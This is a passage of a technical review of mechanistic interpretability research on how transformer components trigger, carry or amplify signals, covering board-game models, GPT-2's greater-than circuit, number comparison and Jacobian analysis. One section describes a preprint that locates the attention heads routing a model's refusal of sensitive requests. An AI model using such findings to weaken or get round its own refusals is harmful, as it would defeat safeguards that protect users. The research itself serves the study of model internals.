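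A steering experiment gives another reason for doubt. Adding a vector pointing from the classic game towards NoMidFlip had a significant effect on the model's moves at layer 5 but little effect at layers 1 to 4 or 6 to 8. If the layer-4 MLP multiplied whatever evidence it received about the game, it should also have enlarged a vector added in layers 1 to 3. The result isn't decisive, because probes in layers 1 to 4 were no more accurate than a probe given only the list of moves, so the vector taken from them may not have matched the direction the MLP responds to.

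Steering the whole circuit (the layer-4 MLP, head 5 and the layer-5 MLP) shifted the model's predictions towards either game. The researchers tested this on move lists legal in both games, measuring the probability the model gave to next moves that only one of the games allows. Without steering, the classic game's share of that probability was 0.48. Steering towards the classic game raised it to 0.68, and steering towards NoMidFlip lowered it to 0.01. Steering head 5 alone had a weaker effect, and steering the next-strongest head had none.

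The two shifts are very different in log odds, at about +0.8 and −4.5, although they look similar as shares. Either the model responds much more strongly to evidence for NoMidFlip, or the steering vectors were not equally strong in the two directions. Neither shift can be used to calculate a gain, because the researchers did not compare the size of an added vector with the change it caused in the next component.

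The circuit matters for few predictions. Disabling it lowered the probability of a legal move only from 0.999 to 0.964. The probability of a move legal only in the wrong game rose more than a hundredfold, but only from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

The layer at which the model decides also depends on the pair of games. The researchers trained another model on classic Othello and DelFlank, a game in which trapped pieces disappear from the board. These games diverge so soon that the researchers expected only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to be legal in both at move 10. In this model, steering worked in layers 2 and 3 and had essentially no effect in layer 5. Steering in layer 2 also helped a probe read the DelFlank board three layers later, raising its accuracy from 67.1% to 77.4%. The same architecture can therefore respond strongly to early steering in one task and hardly at all in another.

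Chawla and colleagues trained each model only once, so a second training run might divide the work differently among the layers.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small

Number comparison shows the output more clearly, because the answer is a token whose score researchers can measure directly. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a valid continuation. Over 10,000 sentences, the total probability of the valid years exceeded that of the invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points.

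The researchers traced the behaviour with path patching, using replacement activations from sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that receives these activations promotes years after 01, including many that are too early for the original sentence.

Several attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and bring it to the last token. When projected through the unembedding, their output promotes the start year more than any other token, so after "1732" it most strongly promotes "32", which is a wrong answer. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 then promote the years above 32, and the MLP in layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after it. The MLPs therefore translate a signal for a wrong token into support for the right ones.

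Hanna and colleagues also separated each MLP's direct path from its paths through later MLPs. The last column below divides the sum of the two losses by the direct loss, which gives a rough gain if the losses are additive.

| MLP | Loss through the direct path | Loss through later MLPs | Rough gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% | 3.8 |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% | 2.1 |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% | 1.3 |

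The layer-8 MLP fits the description of a weak component with a large later effect. But its output, read through the unembedding, mostly marked the start year and showed no general preference for later years, so the later MLPs must have done more than amplify a preference it had already formed. Part of the decline down the table occurs because earlier MLPs have more later MLPs to act through (three for layer 8, one for layer 10). The losses are also measured in probability, which flattens out near its limits, so the same experiment in logits could give different ratios.

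The layer-10 MLP sets the boundary largely by adding its neurons' outputs together. Each of its 3,072 neurons adds a fixed pattern of support across the years, and the start year changes only the pattern's strength. A single neuron therefore can't put the boundary at 32 for one sentence and at 60 for another. The summed outputs of the ten most important neurons produced an approximate boundary in the right place.

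The later MLPs respond to the start year even when that leads to an error, so the circuit strengthens whatever answer its input leads to. When the prompt gave the year an event "ended" and GPT-2 small had to predict the year it started, the model used the same circuit and wrongly predicted a later year.

Hanna and colleagues could not establish which part of the start-year signal the MLPs use. The activations at the MLPs' input were neatly ordered by year, but removing the dimensions that showed this order changed little. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could detect in the heads' output lowered the lead only from 81.7 points to 64.7. Doubling or halving the signal along one of these dimensions might therefore not show how the MLPs respond to the whole signal.

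*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, re-examined the task. The researchers trained a substitute for GPT-2 small's MLPs that splits their computation among many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some influential features resembled the earlier neurons. But one promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, which is what accumulation would look like. Another acted only when the start year ended in 11, more like an entry in a lookup table. The researchers chose all the features using a single sentence about the year 1711, so features this narrow may be less typical than they appear.

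Newer models also perform the task well. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports logit differences between 4.3 and 5.0 for three models in the one-billion-parameter class. The heads that attended most selectively to the start decade were in layer 8 of Pythia 1B, layer 12 of OLMo 1B and layer 10 of OLMoE 1B-7B. This selection uses only attention, so it identifies heads that may affect the output but doesn't show that they do.

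### Do the key heads create the signal or enlarge it?

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026), a study for a student workshop, tested six models on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". All six correctly answered "Yes" or "No" at least 98% of the time. The researchers swapped the two numbers to reverse the answer, patched each head's output at the last token, and measured what share of the logit gap each patch closed.

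They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They plotted the stream entering the key head's layer along the top two directions and checked whether the "Yes" and "No" prompts formed separate groups.

| Model | Strongest head | Share closed | Next-strongest head | Groups separate before the head? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Layer 17, head 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | No |
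| Qwen2.5-3B | Layer 24, head 5 | 0.37 | 0.20 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | Layer 22, head 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 18, head 15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | No |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Layer 15, head 4 | 0.23 | 0.09 | Yes, from layer 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | Layer 25, head 8 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Yes, partly from layer 18 |

In the Qwen models, the groups separated only after the key layer. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen heads create the greater-than signal, while the heads in Llama and Gemma read and amplify an existing one.

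This test can easily miss a weak signal. Suppose the stream entering a head has a signal of +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", with a standard deviation of 0.3 around each value. A probe along that direction would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Suppose also that two other directions, which reflect the particular digits in the question, have standard deviations of 5 and 4. Their variances are 25 and 16, while the signal's is only about 1.1. The top two PCA components are therefore the digit directions, and the "Yes" and "No" prompts overlap completely in the plot. If the head then enlarges the signal sixfold, to ±6, its variance rises above 36 and it becomes the top component. The plots would make it look as though the head had created the signal, when it had only amplified it.

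*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that trained networks can use information that explains little of the variance in their activations. A small network learned to report two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and reported both perfectly on new inputs. Just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. The top principal components separated the inputs clearly by the easy property but very little by the hard one.

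The Qwen results also suggest an earlier source. In Qwen2.5-3B, path patching showed that head 12 in layer 20 feeds both key heads in layer 24. The path to one of them closed 0.15 of the gap, and the path to the other closed 0.10. If these scores are on the same scale as those for whole heads, the earlier head accounts for 40% to 50% of the two later heads' effect. It may already carry the result of the comparison, or only digits for the later heads to compare. Swapping the numbers changes both, so the experiment doesn't show which.

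Bhardia and colleagues also added varying amounts of each key head's main output direction and found that the log odds of "Yes" against "No" changed almost linearly with the amount added. They take this as evidence that the heads contribute additively and do not act as a threshold or gate. However, the test covers only what happens after the heads, not how the heads respond to a stronger or weaker input.

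Even for the later layers, a straight line fits both accumulation and multiplication. Only the slope would differ (1 versus 6 in the three-component network), so telling them apart requires comparing the slope with the head's direct effect, a comparison the study does not report. The study does find that one of the key heads in Qwen2.5-3B is the largest contributor to a layer 30 neuron that strongly promotes "Yes", so at least some of the head's effect passes through later components.

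The evidence for amplification in Llama and Gemma is weaker still. Separation is visible before the key head, so the signal was already a large part of the variation there, and these models are poor examples of a weak signal that grows. Bhardia and colleagues also argue that no small set of heads stands out in either model. That fits Gemma, but in Llama the strongest head scored 2.6 times as high as the next, a wider margin than in any of the Qwen models. The PCA plots do not show that one family creates a signal and the others amplify it, though the families may well compute the comparison differently.

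### Local comparisons that combine into one answer

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, followed a comparison through individual neurons. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", and traced the steps at the position of the second number:

1. **Bringing the numbers together.** By layer 13, the model has encoded the size of each number along a direction at that number's own position. A head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the second number's position. The stream there then contains the sum $v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2)$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are nearly perpendicular directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ rise roughly with the logarithm of the number.
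2. **Comparing locally.** Neurons in the layer-14 MLP respond to limited ranges. One might be active only when both numbers are of middling size and the second is larger.
3. **Combining the results.** Neurons in the layer-15 MLP draw on these local comparisons. They are positive when the second number is larger and negative when it is smaller, whatever the range. Together they write the answer along a single direction.

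To test the first step, the researchers ran the model on one pair of numbers and replaced only the part of the stream in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ with its value from another pair. The plane has 2 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions. If the model is processing 3 and 10 and the replacement comes from 60 and 10, the model treats the first number as the larger one and answers "3". This worked on 81% of prompts when the two pairs differed in the first number, and on 95% when they differed in the second.

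They then made the same replacement but froze later MLP outputs at their values from the unaltered run. Freezing just 12 neurons, six in each of the two MLPs, made the replacement much less effective. As a control, they also froze 12 randomly chosen neurons. Freezing would have changed nothing if the MLPs contributed the same amount whatever was in the plane, so accumulation alone can't explain how the numbers in the plane affect the answer.

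The freezing test can't distinguish multiplication from triggering, because holding the later component fixed removes its response in both cases. The neurons' behaviour suggests something closer to triggering. Before the MLPs, the signal reflects how far apart the two numbers are. On a logarithmic scale, 99 and 12 are about ten times as far apart as 62 and 50. After layer 15, the answer direction encodes only which number is larger. If the two pairs produce equally strong answers, the close pair's difference has been amplified about ten times as much as the distant pair's. Multiplying both differences by the same constant would have kept the tenfold ratio between them.

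The difference is also easy to read before the MLPs act, because a straight line in the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. The MLPs turn this graded difference into a nearly binary answer. A gain in logits would be meaningless here because nothing at the second number's position can directly affect the next word.

Hindupur and colleagues found some of the directions by training them to change the model's answer, a method that can find shortcuts the model does not normally use. The layer-15 answer direction, which they trained on changes to the first number, succeeded every time in such cases but in only 65.5% of cases where the second number changed, so one direction may not carry the whole answer. They also say that the model might still solve the task in other ways without these neurons.

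Their findings weaken the case that the Qwen heads create the greater-than signal. At the first number's position, the top principal component had little causal effect, and a different direction controlled the comparison. The answer direction was also present at the second number by layer 15. In Qwen2.5-7B, a closely related model, Bhardia and colleagues placed the key head in layer 18, so that head could be copying a finished answer from the second number to the last token. This still needs testing because the two studies used different questions.

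A related experiment with three numbers shows how copying can look like sudden growth. At each new number, the model computes whether that number is the largest so far, and a head in layer 20 copies the result to the last token. At that layer, the effect of patching the stream at the last token rose from an average of 9% of the possible change in the answer to 55%. Measured only at the last token, the effect appears to grow sixfold in one layer, although the model had already made the comparisons at the numbers themselves.

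### Which process does each case favour?

Rescaling explains none of these cases, because their components favour particular squares, years or answers instead of enlarging every difference equally. The evidence for the other three processes varies by case.

| Case | Process the evidence favours | What would test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Early evidence about the game, up to the layer-4 MLP | Accumulation, since the MLP seems to derive new evidence from the board | Strengthen the early evidence while keeping the board representation fixed |
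| Layer-4 MLP to layer-5 head 5 in the board-game model | Multiplication or triggering, if the head depends on the MLP as the ablations suggest | Scale the MLP's output at every move and measure the head's response |
| Start year to later MLPs in GPT-2 small | Multiplication or triggering, with accumulation across neurons | Vary the strength of the heads' output without changing the year |
| Key Qwen heads to the "Yes" or "No" answer | Multiplication or accumulation, since the response is nearly linear | Compare the slope of the response with the heads' direct effect |
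| Key heads in Llama and Gemma | Undecided | Measure how the heads respond to a stronger or weaker input |
| Two numbers to one answer direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Triggering, with a soft threshold that lies where the two numbers are equal | Measure the answer direction as the numbers move gradually closer together |

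## Can a component that adds almost nothing to the output still decide it?

A component with almost no direct effect can still change an answer by changing what later components write. Researchers have found candidates for such components in several models. But the single heads they tested moved the output only slightly, and the large effects came from groups of components.

A *trigger* is a component that adds little to the output directly, but its state determines whether later components act. A *carrier* is a component that directly contributes much of the final logit difference.

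### What would show that a component is a trigger?

Suppose component A in the small network adds only 0.01 to the logit difference on one prompt. B adds 1.0 if A is active and nothing otherwise, and C adds 2.8 either way. The difference is then 3.81, of which A directly contributes 0.3%. On a second prompt, A is inactive and the difference is 2.8.

Three measurements together would identify A as a trigger. First, A's direct effect is small, at 0.01. Second, replacing A's output with its output from the second prompt lowers the logit difference by 1.01, about a hundred times the direct effect. Third, removing A lowers B's contribution from 1.0 to zero.

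Each result alone has another explanation. A small direct effect could mean the component does nothing. Swapping a component's activation could change the output because the component is a carrier. A later component's contribution could fall simply because the removal changed the final divisor.

Even all three together don't show that A works as a switch, since they would come out the same if B wrote 100 times whatever A wrote.

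### A head that direct attribution ranks 292nd

*How Alignment Routes*, a single-author preprint, applies all three tests to the step between recognising a sensitive request and refusing it. The main measurements for each model use 120 sensitive prompts, each paired with a matched control.

A head's direct score is how much more it favours refusal words over the start of an ordinary answer on the sensitive prompt than on the control. In Qwen3-8B, one head about halfway through the network contributed less than 1% of the total and ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads. It ranked between 277th and 314th on four closely related versions of the score, so its low rank doesn't depend on the exact choice of words.

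For the second test, the author swapped a head's activations between the two prompts. Let $\ell(s)$ be the average negative log-probability per token of the ordinary answer after the sensitive prompt, and $\ell(c)$ the same quantity after the control. If $h \leftarrow c$ means that head $h$ has its activations from the control prompt, and $h \leftarrow s$ the reverse, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\ell(s) - \ell(s;\,h \leftarrow c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\ell(c;\,h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c)}{\ell(s) - \ell(c)}$$

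with the top and bottom of each fraction averaged over all pairs. A necessity of 100% would mean that swapping this one head made the ordinary answer as probable as it is after the control prompt.

The table gives the results for the candidate trigger in each of three models. The last column adds up the changes in all the later heads tested, including those that rose.

| Model | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads that fell after removal | Summed change in later heads (logits) |
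|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 | −0.04 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 | −0.01 |

The swap effects in Qwen are tiny but unlikely to be chance. When the author randomly reversed the signs of the measurements 10,000 times, no run produced as strong a combination of necessity and sufficiency. The head had the strongest combined effect of the ten the author swapped. An earlier screen had selected those ten, so a stronger trigger could exist among the other 1,142 heads.

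Necessity was about three times sufficiency in Qwen and six times in Gemma. This is expected if later components need inputs besides this head's, as B needed both A and D in the earlier example. In Phi the two were nearly equal.

The changes in later heads are small too. In Qwen, the contributions of five later heads each fell by 0.002 to 0.028 logits, and the contribution of the sixth rose by 0.018. Together, these changes lower the total by 0.04 logits, which changes the odds of refusal by about 4%.

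Removing almost any head would cause some of this drop. In a check on 20 pairs, removing random heads at similar depths lowered the later heads' contributions by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most, compared with 10.5% for the candidate trigger. In the Gemma data, the contribution of one head in an earlier layer than the candidate also fell, by 0.001 logits. That head's output cannot depend on later layers, so its contribution can have changed only through the final normalisation. Two later heads' contributions fell by about five and nine times as much, so this rescaling probably explains only a small part of their change.

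The preprint calls the later heads "amplifiers" based on their test results, not on a measured multiplication of the signal. In the swap test, for example, a head is an amplifier candidate if it has some necessity and little sufficiency. No experiment in the preprint varied the trigger's strength and measured how much the later heads' output changed. The existing results can't be used to calculate a gain either, because the direct effects are in logits and the swap effects are shares of a gap in log-probability.

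Each of the later heads tested in Qwen also contributed less than 1% directly. Most of the direct attribution came from other heads and from MLPs. The MLPs supplied 23% of it on varied prompts and 61% on prompts about a single topic. The removal test therefore links one weak contributor to several others, but it doesn't show how much the main direct contributors depend on the trigger.

### Heads with no direct effect on a wrong sign

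Mathematical errors are easier to measure because the error can be a single token. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes a minus where a plus belongs, or the reverse, and then does the remaining arithmetic correctly. The problems were 4×4 determinants and integrals that need integration by parts. They collected 1,528 such errors and 1,725 correct solutions from five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters.

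The researchers replayed each solution up to the sign in question and measured the sign's lead, which is the logit of the sign the model wrote minus the logit of the other sign. They used a first batch of cases to choose which components to test, then repeated the tests on new cases.

In Gemma-3-27B, the tested attention heads in layer 60 had direct effects of about zero, but removing them changed the lead on integration problems.

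| What the researchers removed | Change in lead, first 70 errors | Change in lead, 73 new errors |
|---|---|---|
| One head that supports the written sign | −1.01 | −0.45 |
| One head that opposes it | +1.36 | +0.51 |
| All the supporting heads together | −1.64 | −0.80 |
| Control heads | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| The sign signal in the main late MLPs | −2.86 | −0.91 |

The heads' direct effect is zero, so their gain is undefined, as in any case of pure mediation. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the heads act through the MLPs after them. Direct attribution cannot detect this route, as Gema and colleagues also point out. Only two MLPs follow these heads, in layer 60 and the last layer, so freezing both while removing the heads would test the inference.

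The heads influence the sign but rarely decide it. Even removing all the supporting heads at once changed the sign in only 5 of the 73 new errors.

Single heads had even smaller effects in the other models. The largest was 0.46 logits, for a head in Phi-4, and it disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In Qwen-2.5-72B, removing all the attention in layer 77 corrected none of 191 errors. The paper reports 0.46 as the largest single-head effect in any model, although a Gemma head had an effect of 1.01 in the first batch of errors. Removing either head alone never changed the written sign.

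The Phi-4 head is the opposite of a trigger. Its direct effect on determinant errors was 2.89 logits, larger than that of any MLP layer in the model, but the output hardly depended on it.

Late MLPs had more influence, mainly as a group. The researchers subtracted the unembedding column for plus from the column for minus to get a sign direction, then removed only the part of each MLP's output along that direction. In Llama-3.3-70B, doing this in five late layers together reduced the wrong sign's lead by 4.25 logits on 192 new determinant errors, compared with 1.79 for the strongest layer alone.

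In Qwen, removing the five layers together lowered the lead by 2.52 logits on 147 errors. Removing only the strongest layer lowered it by 0.46, and removing only the next strongest by 0.42. If the five layers acted independently, the total drop would be at most 2.14. The larger drop suggests that the layers interact. For example, the others may compensate when only one is missing.

The same test failed in Phi-4. Removing the sign direction from the chosen layers lowered the lead by 0.19 logits, while removing it from random sets of five layers lowered the lead by 2.70 on average. High direct scores did not identify the layers that the wrong sign depended on.

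Agarwal and colleagues use the word "amplifier" differently from the refusal study. They mean a layer whose direct contribution favours whichever sign the model writes. On determinant errors, the last MLP in Llama added 2.99 logits for plus when the model wrote plus and 1.13 for minus when it wrote minus. A layer that computed the sign itself would show the same pattern, so the label doesn't establish that the layer strengthened an earlier decision.

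Unlike amplifiers, "stamps" push the output towards minus whether the model writes plus or minus. One stamp, the MLP in layer 75 of Qwen, contributed 0.72 logits towards minus when the model wrote plus and 1.74 when it wrote minus. The 0.72 common to both cases could be plain accumulation, but the extra 1.02 appeared only when the model wrote minus, so even a stamp seems to respond to something earlier in the network.

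### From an injected concept to a yes-or-no report

The most complete chain of causal tests comes from a more artificial task. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as "bread", to the residual stream of Gemma3-27B, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. With the vector multiplied by four and added at layer 37 of 62, the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials across 500 concepts. It never reported one in trials where no vector was added.

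The vector represents "bread", not "yes", so something later has to turn its presence into a report. To find out what, the researchers described each MLP's computation as a set of features, using a tool similar to Goodfire's substitute for the MLPs of GPT-2 small. They identified two groups:

- **Evidence features** are most common just after the injection, in layer 38. They become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, and others to interjections and informal transitions.
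- **"No" features** are in layers 45 to 61. They have the largest direct effects in favour of answering "No", and are most active when there is no injection.

The paper proposes that the injection activates evidence features, which suppress the "No" features, allowing the model to answer "Yes". It calls the evidence features "evidence carriers" and the "No" features "gates", but in the terms used above, the evidence features are the triggers and the "No" features are the carriers.

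The researchers tested the links by resetting features to their activity in a run without an injection, and by copying features' activity from a run with an injection into one without. In both cases they kept the model's own MLPs and added the change to the MLPs' output.

| Link tested | Result of resetting | Result of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence features to the strongest "No" feature | Its activity roughly doubles | – |
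| Evidence features to the report | Detection falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | Detection rises to about 10.5% |
| "No" features to the report | Detection falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Detection rises to at most 25.1% |
| Features that most favour "Yes" directly, to the report | No meaningful change | Detection stays near zero |

The link from the injection to the evidence features needs no separate test, because the injection is itself an intervention. Resetting evidence features tests the next link, from those features to the "No" features. It raised the activity of the strongest "No" feature for all six concepts examined, while resetting features with weak predicted influence had little effect.

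The last row shows most clearly that choosing components by their direct effects can mislead. The 200 features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" had no measurable influence on whether the model produced it. The answer depended instead on the loss of support for "No".

The evidence features have a large effect only in very large numbers. The researchers had to reset about 441,000 of them to lower detection by 64%, while resetting 200 "No" features lowered it by 74%. Copying the evidence features alone restored only about a quarter of the normal detection rate, so the report also depends on something else that the injection changes. The researchers think attention as a whole may also help pass the signal on, although removing entire attention layers had little effect.

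Resetting the "No" features left most of the information about the concept intact, but that information no longer led to a "Yes". When the researchers started the model's answer with the claim that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before the reset.

Each link in the chain has been tested separately, but resetting the evidence features while freezing the "No" features would show how much of the effect follows this chain. The evidence features also meet the first requirement for a trigger only loosely. The researchers chose them by how they responded to the injection and whether their output weights opposed the "No" features, rather than by whether their direct effect on "Yes" versus "No" was small.

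The injected vector also differs from the weak signals a model produces by itself. The strongest "No" feature explains little alone, since its activity had a correlation of only −0.23 with detection. The chain also seems to depend on later training. Without that training, false reports were as common as true ones, and resetting or copying any single layer's output had no meaningful effect.

### Does the later response scale with the trigger or switch on?

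When researchers varied the strength of a signal, the internal response was mostly gradual. The refusal study doesn't show whether the response is gradual in its case, because the author only swapped or removed the head's activations. The head attended mainly to the sensitive word on one kind of prompt and to punctuation on the other. This could reflect a switch in the head's state, but it doesn't show how later heads respond to a signal of intermediate strength.

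The sign-error study has graded data for the late MLPs. Agarwal and colleagues subtracted the sign direction from one layer's output at several doses:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $h$ is the layer's output, $\hat d$ is the sign direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the dose. A dose of 1 removes the layer's signal along that direction, and a dose of 2 reverses it.

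| Layer (determinant errors) | Doses | Change in the wrong sign's lead | Change per unit of dose | Signs that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, layer 77 | 0.5, 1, 2 | −0.21, −0.44, −0.90 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.45 | 2, 2, 6 of 204 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 60 | 0.5, 1, 2 | −0.14, −0.28, −0.56 | 0.29, 0.28, 0.28 | 2, 6, 18 of 215 |
| Phi-4, layer 37 | 5, 8, 12 | −5.6, −9.5, −15.0 | 1.12, 1.19, 1.25 | 0, 3, 12 of 57 |

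In all three models, the lead changed almost in proportion to the dose. Counting only changed signs would make the effect look more like a switch. In Phi-4, the wrong sign started so far ahead that none of the 57 signs changed at a dose of 5, even though the lead had already fallen by 5.6 logits.

However, the straight line is better evidence about carriers than about triggers. The doses act along the direction that the unembedding reads, so much of each change may be a direct effect, and a direct effect is proportional to the dose unless the final divisor changes. The Gemma heads with no direct effect are better candidates for triggers, but the graded tests covered only MLPs.

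In the introspection study, the features at both ends of the chain respond gradually. Evidence features become steadily more active as the injection gets stronger. The strongest "No" feature is most active with no injection and becomes less active as the injected vector grows in either direction. Simple multiplication would instead lower its activity on one side and raise it on the other. The gradual change also differs from the abrupt threshold that perturbation experiments look for. If each evidence feature responds to one direction of change and all of them suppress the same "No" feature, that feature would respond to the size of the injection regardless of its direction.

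A second experiment supports this. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model could usually detect and injected the difference between the two, first with one sign and then with the opposite sign. The model detected both injections for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts that it usually missed. If detection were proportional to the signal along a single direction, the model should not have detected both injections for any pair.

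Only the final report looks like a switch. The researchers moved the injected vector in small steps from the average undetected concept (0) to the average detected concept (1) and beyond. The detection rate rose along an S-shaped curve and passed 50% at about 1.15.

Softmax would produce a threshold-like curve even if every component responded in proportion to the strength of the injection. Suppose that as the injection gets stronger, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" rises in equal steps from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4. If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "Yes" goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Plotting the logit difference against injection strength would show whether the apparent threshold arises inside the network or only from converting logits into probabilities.

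## How strongly do later layers respond to a very small change?

Later layers can amplify some very small changes many times over, but mainly those along a few directions in the residual stream. Researchers don't yet know whether the signals for right answers usually lie along those directions.

Very small changes are easier to analyse than large ones. If later layers respond smoothly, their response to a small enough change is proportional to it, so a single matrix describes how they respond to every such change. Larger changes can cross thresholds, and a single matrix can't describe the effect.

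### Gains along particular directions

This matrix is the *Jacobian*. For layer $l$, it holds the derivative of each entry of the stream after the layer with respect to each entry before it:

$$J_l = \frac{\partial z^l}{\partial z^{l-1}} = I + \frac{\partial\,(a^l + m^l)}{\partial z^{l-1}}$$

The identity matrix $I$ appears because the residual stream carries every change forward unaltered. The other term is the response of the layer's heads and MLP. To follow a small change $\delta$ from the input of layer $k$ to the end of the network, we multiply the Jacobians of all the layers on the way:

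$$P_k = J_L\,J_{L-1}\cdots J_k, \qquad \text{change in logit difference} \approx \frac{u \cdot (P_k\,\delta)}{\sigma(z^L)}$$

Let $u$ be the answer direction, and hold the final divisor fixed. The direct effect of $\delta$ is $u \cdot \delta$ divided by that divisor, so the gain for a small change is $u \cdot (P_k\,\delta)$ divided by $u \cdot \delta$. For the three-component network in which B multiplies, this gain is the slope of 6 from attribution patching. The matrix $P_k$ depends on the activation at which we compute it, so it differs between prompts.

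*Singular value decomposition* splits any such matrix into separate gains:

$$P_k = \sum_i \mu_i\,e_i\,v_i^\top$$

The input directions $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions $e_i$. A change of length 1 along $v_i$ comes out along $e_i$ with length $\mu_i$. The numbers $\mu_i$ are the singular values, and each is a gain in length along one input direction. Putting this into the formula for the logit difference gives

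$$\text{change in logit difference} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma(z^L)} \sum_i \mu_i\,(v_i \cdot \delta)\,(e_i \cdot u)$$

A large gain in length is therefore not enough to change the answer. Suppose the divisor is 1 and a change has 0.3 of its length along an input direction with a gain of 10. If the matching output direction is perpendicular to $u$, the logit difference doesn't change. If the gain is only 2, but the change has a component of 0.5 along the input direction and the output direction has a dot product of 0.8 with $u$, the logit difference increases by 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8 logits.

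### Growth that eigenvalues miss

Eigenvalues are a more familiar summary of a matrix, but they can hide growth. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it maps onto itself. Both eigenvalues of this matrix are 0.9:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

A change of (1, 0) shrinks to (0.9, 0), as expected from the eigenvalues. But a change of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9), about five times as long. The singular values, 5.16 and 0.16, show this growth. The matrix is *non-normal*, meaning it has no full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, so its eigenvalues don't give its gains.

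If we apply $M$ repeatedly, the change grows only temporarily. It is 9 times its original length after two steps and peaks at about 19 times after nine or ten. After 32 steps, the number of layers in Llama 3.1 8B, it is still 6 times its original length, and it drops below that length only after 55 steps. A network with a few dozen layers can therefore end while a change is still enlarged, even if the change would eventually die out.

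This kind of growth comes from converting signal in another direction into the answer direction, though it can look like amplification of an existing preference. Suppose the answer direction is the first coordinate, and a component writes (0.2, 0.2). After one step the first coordinate is 0.9 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.18, which is 5.9 times its starting value. The part that already favoured the answer contributes only 0.18, down from 0.2. The other 1.0 comes from the second coordinate, which had no direct effect on the answer before the step.

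### A few directions dominate over the whole depth

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B at the last token of 1,000 text samples. They then multiplied the layers together and measured the *effective rank*, which estimates how many directions share the gain:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right), \qquad p_i = \frac{\mu_i^2}{\sum_j \mu_j^2}$$

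Effective rank measures how many directions have substantial gain. If ten directions have equal gains and the rest have none, it is 10. In Llama, it was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. In Gemma, it fell to 5.9 over 42 layers. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that changes along only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions persist through all the layers.

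The effective rank measures how unequal the gains are, so "survive" is too strong a word. Suppose seven directions have a gain of 100 and the other 4,089 have a gain of 1. Every change reaches the end at its original size or larger, yet the effective rank is only about 12. The result shows that a few directions have far larger gains than the rest, but the others may still carry useful signals.

The collapse seems to come from training. An untrained copy of OLMo with random weights had an effective rank of about 326 over the whole depth, compared with about 42 after training. This is a fall by a factor of about eight, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude. Only the untrained model's effective rank for the last layer alone, 4,006, is about a hundred times as large as 42.

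To save computation, all the Llama figures and those for OLMo's whole-depth products use only the 512 largest singular values, so none of them can exceed 512. The true value for Llama's last layer may be well above 436. The untrained model's apparent fall from 4,006 to 326 may be largely due to this limit, since the 4,006 was calculated without it.

### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts also tested whether non-normality causes the collapse. They used the Schur decomposition, which rewrites a Jacobian in a set of perpendicular axes:

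$$J_l = Q_l\,(\Lambda_l + c\,N_l)\,Q_l^{*}$$

The columns of $Q_l$ are the axes, and $Q_l^{*}$ converts back to the original coordinates. $\Lambda_l$ contains the eigenvalues, and $N_l$ contains the terms that carry a change from one axis to another. The trained model has $c = 1$, and setting $c$ to 0 removes the non-normal part without changing the eigenvalues. The matrix $M$ is already in this form, with the 5 as its non-normal part. Removing the 5 leaves a matrix that shrinks every change by 10%, and the effective rank rises from 1.01 to 2.

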